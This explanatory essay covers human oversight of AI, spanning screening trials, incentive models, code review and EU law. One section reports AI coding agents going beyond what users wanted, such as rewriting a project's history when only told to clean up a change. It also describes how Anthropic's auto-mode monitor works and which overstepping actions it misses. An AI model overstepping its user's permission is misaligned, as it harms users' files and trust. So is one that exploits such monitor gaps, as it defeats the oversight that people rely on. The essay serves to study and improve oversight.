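The software alone would get 900 scans right, and the doctor alone 895. With deferral, the hospital gets 686 + 154 + 90 = 930 right, and the doctor reads only 100 scans. If the software instead handed over every scan on which it was less than 80% confident, she would also get the faint images. She would then read three times as many scans, and the number of correct readings would drop to 916.

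Independent judgment could do better still. If the doctor's and the software's mistakes are unrelated within each type of scan, they will disagree on 168 scans and both be wrong on 18 or 19. If a second doctor settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, the hospital gets about 948 scans right, 18 more than with deferral, but this takes 1,168 human readings instead of 100. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two readers of the same image tend to make some of the same mistakes.

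Deferral also changes the skill the doctor needs. Under the joint-accuracy formula, she helps only if she can tell the software's errors from its right answers. With deferral, she just has to read her own scans well, because the rule has already identified the type of scan on which the software is weak.

### When the rule goes out of date

The rule depends on estimates of how accurate the doctor and the software are, and either estimate can become wrong. Suppose a less experienced doctor takes over and reads only 55% of the old-injury scans correctly. The rule still sends her all 100, so the total read correctly falls to 895, five fewer than the software would get alone. Deferral may itself reduce doctors' accuracy, because a doctor who sees only difficult scans gets little practice with ordinary ones and may be less able to take them over if the software fails.

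Wrong confidence estimates can do more damage. Software is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose a new scanner cuts the software's accuracy on clear images from 98% to 80%, but the software still reports 98%. The rule leaves those 700 scans with the software, and the total drops to 804. With correct estimates, the rule would have given them to the original doctor, for a total of 909. The hospital may not notice for a long time, because no person reads the scans where the errors occur.

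*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect patients' care, and found that the data had shifted enough that the system's thresholds needed recalibrating.

A hospital that uses deferral therefore needs someone to review results across many cases. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs. Someone doing systemic oversight can retrain the software or change the rule. In the example, she would have to compare a sample of the scans the software called clear with confirmed diagnoses, since neither partner's confidence would reveal the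 problem.

### Breast screening

Researchers have tested the division of work between people and machines more thoroughly in breast screening than in any other field. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI support.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the triage rule. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores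 of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Cancers found per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Women called back per 1,000** | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
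| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The difference in callbacks could be due to chance. Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some cancers would never have harmed them. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

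*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported that result in January 2026. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was at most 20% worse, but it didn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose by a statistically significant amount, but any harmless cancers among the extra ones found would also raise it. Hernström and colleagues found more early "in situ" cancers with AI, though none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

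In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports letting a machine decide how much human attention a case gets, a more cautious step than letting it decide cases alone. The trial tested the machine's scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' screening experience, so a programme that leaves single readings to beginners might get worse results.

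The German PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Its software labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" and showed nothing for the uncertain ones. It applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these mammograms first, and the software showed an alert and the place to look only if she found nothing suspicious. She could then change her mind or reject the alert.

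Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 callbacks and 204 cancer diagnoses. They also called back 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 callbacks for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for the accepted alerts. Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, while the callback rate was about the same.

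PRAIM wasn't randomised, and radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the mammograms marked "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest. This skewed the comparison by leaving more of the cancers in the group read without the viewer. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for this, and their result held up in several checks. Some of these researchers work for the company that makes the AI software.

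They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. A screening programme might accept that trade-off, but those 20 women would not have been diagnosed. The calculation also depends on radiologists reading the remaining mammograms just as well if all of them were difficult.

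Other programmes have tried having people and AI judge independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study didn't see the AI's results. If the AI scored a mammogram above a set level, it went to a joint review even if no radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer callbacks.

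### When a better machine makes people try less

So far, we have assumed that the doctor reads each scan equally well however good the software is. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans dropped that assumption in a 2020 model. In their model, an employee decides how much effort to make, and she has less reason to try if the machine will probably get the answer right without her. Miller (2020) explains that a firm can therefore end up worse off by improving its AI.

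Suppose, as a simplified example, that a doctor who reads carefully catches 60% of the software's errors and never overturns a right answer. She thinks careful reading is worth the effort only if at least 6% of the software's answers are wrong.

| Accuracy of the software alone | Does the doctor read carefully? | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 96% |
| 95% | No | 95% |
| 98% | No | 98% |

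A hospital with 90% accurate software would lose a percentage point of overall accuracy by upgrading to 95% software, but gain two by upgrading to 98% software, which is accurate enough to make this doctor's effort unnecessary. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar result, in which people work at full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold and then suddenly cut back.

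Athey's model sorts AI into four types by who has authority and how good the machine is, including these three. "Replacement" AI is good enough to decide alone. "Unreliable" AI also has authority, but it fails often enough that people stay alert and correct it. "Augmentation" AI is good, but the firm leaves the decision to a person because people with authority put more effort into gathering information. That person's biases then have more influence, so a firm may accept more human bias, Bryant's first risk, to reduce overdependence, the second.

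With "antagonistic" AI, the firm benefits from a machine whose proposals the person dislikes. In Athey's example, a hiring manager prefers people like himself. If an unbiased tool recommends others, he has a reason to read every application closely so that he can argue for his favourites. This makes him work harder but doesn't remove his bias. If the firm lets the tool overrule him, hiring may become fairer, but he may stop making the effort.

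The model is not a reason to install bad software in a hospital, because 40% of the extra errors would still reach patients. The hospital could instead pay the doctor to read carefully, but this becomes expensive as software improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) attributes this finding to Bastani and Cachon, who showed it for certain payment schemes. Suppose the doctor gets a bonus for each correct final answer. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, careful reading raises her chance of the bonus by six percentage points. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, careful reading raises her chance by only 0.6 points, so the bonus has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. The hospital would also pay the bonus on nearly every scan, including those she never looked at.

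All of this is theory, and it treats attention as a choice. Bainbridge's operators lost concentration even when highly motivated, so a better bonus might not have helped.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write software raise the same problem at a much faster pace, because an agent may run hundreds of commands a day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. People seem to examine one large decision more closely than many small ones, although plans also give them more to disagree with.

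Anthropic tested what users miss by having a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so human approval added almost nothing. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions.

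Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that combines deferral with intervention. Reading files and editing within the project need no check. For riskier actions, a fast filter looks for anything suspicious, and a slower model reasons about what the filter flags. Both see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

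The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

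If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then in 10,000 actions the check would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. A user as inattentive as the testers would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. A user who read every request carefully might do better than the check, and Anthropic says that auto mode isn't a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Auto mode nevertheless became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

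Many users had already stopped approving every action. Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which jc-aiwiki summarises, found that new users let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, and the most experienced users more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They were apparently moving from approval to intervention. That could be a better use of their attention, but users who no longer approve each step can object only by interrupting, and the study doesn't establish that they interrupted at the right moments.

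### The growing load of code review

Even if an agent does nothing dangerous, somebody has to decide whether its code is good enough to use. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which a colleague traditionally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. The company's technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI, and by April 2026 they had done so.

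Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company handled the extra load mainly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A human review with written comments** | 39% | 21% |
| **An automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

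People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the total grew faster, so the number that no person reviewed was about nine times as high. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes each month as before, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes didn't become more common after AI-written changes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence against slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may not see the same growth.

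Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the accounts the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before coding agents.

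Automated code review may not reduce the burden on developers as much as managers hope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which is itself a kind of review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, bots submitted more and larger changes. Changes from people rose at first, then fell below the level in comparable projects.

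### How well can AI judge?

If people can't keep up, AI could do more of the judging. The permission check shows that this can work for a narrow question with a fairly clear answer. Judging the quality of open-ended work is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and another human researcher would reach an estimated 77%.

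The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may not have been better than chance. Researchers also disagreed considerably with each other. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences and kept only pairs with confident ratings and a clear gap in scores. Even then, the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Skill at other work may not carry over to this kind of judgment, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance though they are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

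Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output. A company that used the same model to write and review code could therefore get a favourable review of mediocre code. Using a different model for the review might help, unless it has the same preferences.

Machines can also rely too much on other machines. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program, some of them false. The models accepted false reassurance more readily than false warnings. When a note incorrectly indicated that a safety check was present, they found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. When a note incorrectly indicated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

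Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Liu and Gao got a better result by checking each note against the code in a separate step and showing the model which notes failed. When the notes were falsely reassuring, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

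## How can the human supervisor stay independent and competent?

No matter how a hospital divides the work, somebody has to judge at least a sample of the software's answers. The hospital can try to keep that person from accepting errors, to expose her biases and to preserve her skills. Each measure has a drawback, and some reduce one of Bryant's risks by increasing the other.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

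To limit over-reliance, a hospital can hide the software's answer until the doctor has recorded her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 online participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. The other two designs showed the AI's suggestion only on request or after a wait. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often with these three designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

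People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that let its doctors vote on the interface might therefore choose the one that protects patients least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who enjoy it less are more likely to over-rely, so the designs may be least effective for the people who particularly need them.

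Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

A small loss of this kind can cancel the benefit. Suppose that deciding first lets the selective doctor catch 70% of the software's errors instead of 60%. If the software is 90% accurate, she corrects ten more errors in a thousand scans. But the gain disappears if she also rejects ten more of the software's 900 right answers, an increase of about 1.1 percentage points. If the software is 99% accurate, an increase of 0.1 points is enough to cancel the gain.

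The doctor also has to read every scan in full, so the software no longer saves her time. A faster version would hide the software's answer on only a random tenth of scans until she gives her own. Her first answers on those scans would show how well she reads without help, and comparing them with her final answers would show how often she abandons a correct judgment.

### Explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

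An explanation usually gives reasons for only one answer. If the software labels a shadow as a fracture and highlights its sharp edge, the doctor sees a real feature of the image, but the highlight would look just as convincing if the shadow were harmless. To judge the answer, she also needs the evidence against it, which she may find only by reading the whole scan.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports better results from five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, a drawn route reduced over-reliance, because following a line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to check reduced it less, and people relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for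 accuracy. A good explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking, in the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile.

Tests with language models fit this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something to check. In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, described earlier, explanations made no clear difference to how often people overrode wrong advice.

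Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that citations, structured replies and a confident tone can make a model seem like an expert, so even sources could mislead a reader who doesn't open them. One alternative is to have the model argue both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 80 people checking facts. People worked faster with a one-sided explanation than with search results, and about as accurately overall, but they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. Arguments on both sides reduced that problem, though people still did no better than with search results.

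Ibrahim and colleagues also describe explanations that adapt to the AI's confidence. The system explains only its top answer when its confidence is high, and presents alternatives when its confidence is low. This approach depends on reliable confidence estimates, which language models have trouble producing, and it wouldn't help if a new scanner had left the software overconfident, as in the earlier example.

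### Seeded errors

The hospital can test whether its doctors still catch mistakes by seeding errors, because it knows the right answers in advance. Hiding the answer or explaining it doesn't provide this test. Airports have used seeded errors for decades under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The system then tells the screener that it was a test, whether she reported the threat or missed it.

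The tests also counter people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Fake threats make targets more common and give the screener prompt feedback, which real bags seldom provide.

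In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that a target's rarity mainly changes how much evidence people need before they report it. Frequent tests may therefore lead a screener to find more weapons but also open more harmless bags.

A hospital could take scans with confirmed fractures, have the software label them "no fracture" and mix them into the doctor's ordinary work. Suppose she catches 30 of 50, or 60%. The standard error is

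√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

so the 95% confidence interval is about 60% ± 14 points, or 46% to 74%. That is too wide to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 35. With 200 seeded errors, the interval narrows to about 53–67%. At one seeded error in every hundred scans, 50 tests take 5,000 scans and 200 take 20,000.

Fifty are still enough to reveal a large loss of skill, even one that hardly affects joint accuracy. The partly deskilled doctor described earlier would go from catching about 30 to catching 15, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

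Seeded errors measure only how often the doctor accepts a wrong answer. A doctor who rejected everything would catch all 50, so the hospital also needs cases in which it knows the software is right. The errors have to be realistic too. If the hospital plants only obvious fractures, it will overestimate how many faint ones she catches. It must also remove every planted answer before anyone uses it to treat a patient.

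Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands used the same method, and it revealed a weakness that users' approval rate alone could not.

### Reasons, comparisons and feedback

Seeded errors are less useful against prejudice, because a doctor may catch them equally well for all patients and still treat real patients differently. One remedy is to require supervisors to write down a reason whenever they override the software. A recruiter who has to write "didn't seem like our kind of person" may reconsider, and the employer can check later whether exceptions made for a given reason turned out well. However, people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, as participants did in the Lund experiment with the switched faces.

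Whether accountability improves judgment depends on what people must answer for and whether they know what their audience wants to hear. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a research review, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more self-critically when they don't know their audience's views and tend to conform when they do. For example, a doctor who believes that management trusts the software will find it easiest to agree with the software.

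Comparing overrides across groups can reveal a bias that no single case would show, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose a doctor reviewing scans overrides the software for 30 of 500 men and 45 of 500 women. Her override rate is 50% higher for women, but the gap could still be due to chance. If ten doctors together showed the same rates across 10,000 patients, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Even then, the software might make more mistakes on women's scans, so the hospital would also have to check how many of the overrides were right.

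Supervisors also can't determine what counts as unfair from numbers alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring tool whose developer regards it as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but with groups this small, picking one more woman would meet the threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier report research in which overseers who saw such figures didn't necessarily consider the process unfair. They add that the developer's threshold doesn't bind an employer's overseer, who has to follow EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics.

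Supervisors can be compared fairly only if they see similar cases. The court's rota made this possible for the bail judges, and a hospital could do the same by assigning scans at random. Comparing ethnic groups also requires data that European privacy law normally restricts. An amendment of July 2026 lets organisations that use AI process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The amendment does not require them to look for bias, and they must delete the data once they have corrected it.

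Finally, supervisors can learn what happened after their decisions. Recruiters could find out how long the candidates they hired as exceptions stayed, and doctors could see the final diagnosis. Similar hindsight feedback improved the shopping assistants. The feedback should include a sample of the answers supervisors accepted, because a doctor who hears only about her overrides won't learn which software errors she missed. For bail judges, feedback will always be one-sided. Its benefit to supervisors in general is plausible but unproven.

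### How a curb on bias can encourage docility

Requiring written reasons, audits or a supervisor's approval for overrides makes overriding more trouble than accepting. Suppose this deters a third of a doctor's overrides, good and bad alike. The table shows the effect on the overconfident and selective doctors from the joint-accuracy calculation.

| | Accuracy, overriding is easy | Accuracy, a third of overrides deterred |
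|---|---|---|
| **Overconfident doctor, software 90% right** | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| **Selective doctor, software 90% right** | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| **Overconfident doctor, software 70% right** | 81.0% | 77.3% |
| **Selective doctor, software 70% right** | 85.9% | 80.6% |

A rule that deters a third of overrides at random shrinks their effect by a third, good or bad. It therefore helps only if a doctor's overrides do more harm than good, and otherwise it makes decisions worse. It does the most damage after the software has become less accurate, because that is when the hospital most needs people to object.

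Requiring supervisors to write a reason for an override might mainly deter weak overrides, which would improve results. But a tired doctor at the end of a shift may skip an override she is sure of to avoid the writing. The requirement would also burden the best bail judges as much as the worst, as a cap on overrides would.

A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by making it as much work to agree with the system as to override it. It could pick one scan in ten at random, before the doctor decides, and ask for her reasons whether she accepts or overrides the system's answer, so that accepting saves her no writing. But the hospital would then get reasons for only about nine of the selective doctor's 87 overrides per thousand scans, so it would take longer to find a pattern. The hospital could also follow the rule in the EU's Platform Work Directive that protects staff from punishment for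 overriding automated decisions.

### Practice and tests without the machine

There is still little evidence that experienced doctors lose skills, but some professions practise without automation as a precaution. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

Practice has to target the right skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A pilot could fly many landings by hand without practising either of these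 skills. For the doctor, the equivalent would be practice on the kinds of scan the software tends to get wrong.

Working without AI can harm patients. If AI raises the detection rate in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points, as the trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues suggest, doing a tenth of examinations without it means missing adenomas in about eight more patients per thousand examinations. Doctors can avoid this harm by practising on old scans, or by recording their own answer before the software shows its answer. Both still take time, and a doctor may not give old scans her full attention if she knows that no patient is waiting.

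Tests on old cases already exist in breast screening. Britain's PERFORMS scheme gives people who read mammograms sets of 60 difficult cases with known outcomes. Chen, Taib and colleagues (2023) used two of these sets to compare an AI with 552 human readers, and found that they were similarly accurate. The same scheme could show whether readers who work with AI every day are getting worse at reading mammograms without it.

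A useful test needs many cases. Peh and colleagues explain that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. They give the standard formula for how reliability improves when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the original reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. If a ten-case test has a reliability of 0.5, a forty-case test of the same kind reaches 0.8. Peh and colleagues also recommend testing a person's own understanding with the AI switched off, and treating a serious failure as a limit on the overall grade, so that good work elsewhere can't make up for it. A doctor who reads 39 scans perfectly but misses an obvious broken neck shouldn't pass on her average.

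An AI's explanations may be able to improve the supervisor's own skill. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that address the difference between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably make. In their experiment with 628 people, those who saw these explanations became better at deciding alone than those who saw ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether such explanations would protect an expert's skill over years.

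### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires some of this for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

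Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see several weaknesses in it:

- The explicit duty falls on the company that supplies the system, although the employer or hospital that uses it controls workload, training and other causes of the bias.
- Suppliers may do no more than add a warning to the instructions. Judging by the trial in Pakistan, where even trained doctors followed planted errors, a warning alone may achieve little.
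- The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. A supplier could comply by making users doubt the system too much, and the people it assesses would bear part of the cost.

Automation bias is also hard to prove, because one wrong decision rarely shows why the person made it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check timestamps for signs that a person approved cases too quickly to have read them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise identifies effective oversight as hard to assess with traditional compliance tests. Seeded errors could provide some of the evidence, since catching only 5 of 50 would be hard to explain as bad luck.

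Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 16%. But if the second person sees the first one's decision and agrees with it, the figure stays at 40%. It will be well above 16% if the same poor photograph misleads them both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, and those are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

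None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on quality management.

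The wording of Article 14 is unchanged, but it may apply less widely. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit the AI Act's requirements, possibly including those on oversight. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff in AI, so employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

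### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents, and it requires safeguards. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene.

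A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The European court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who never invoke it. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the case then returned to the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

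Under the ruling, the supervisor's actual influence matters more than her formal authority. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could have staff who know about automation bias, satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. An employee who behaves like the docile doctor may therefore give the bank no legal protection.

The court set no threshold for "strongly", and agreement rates alone can't supply one, because an employee may have good reasons to follow nearly every score. Counting overrides would also encourage banks to add a few pointless ones. Deliberately inserting wrong scores would provide better evidence, because it would show whether the employee objects to bad ones.

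Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package of privacy reforms on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the Parliament come next. The existing article and the SCHUFA ruling stand until those talks finish.

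### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) objects to the whole approach. He examined 41 policies that banned fully automated decisions, stressed human discretion or demanded "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, so the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. An agency can defend a dubious algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

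Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green wants agencies to stop assuming that human involvement is a safeguard, but he doesn't want to remove people from decisions.

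Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They say that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that bad arrangements create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But they respond by raising the standard, so that oversight counts as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A doctor's signature that never changes anything would not meet that standard. They also say oversight should extend beyond the person handling each case to people who monitor results over time and others who enforce the rules.

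Green's own remedy can also fail. Approval before adoption relies on evidence that may go out of date, for example if a new scanner makes the software less accurate after the vote. Institutions can also ignore what they learn, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. But Robodebt partly supports Green, because an honest public justification would have had to address the government lawyers' early warning.

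Another reply is that human review can help even when it catches few errors. Someone who is refused a loan may know something that the score leaves out, and needs to be heard by a person with authority. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did correct some of their tool's mistakes, so Green's pessimism doesn't hold everywhere. Under his requirement of evidence, an agency could still use such workers if it had tested them.

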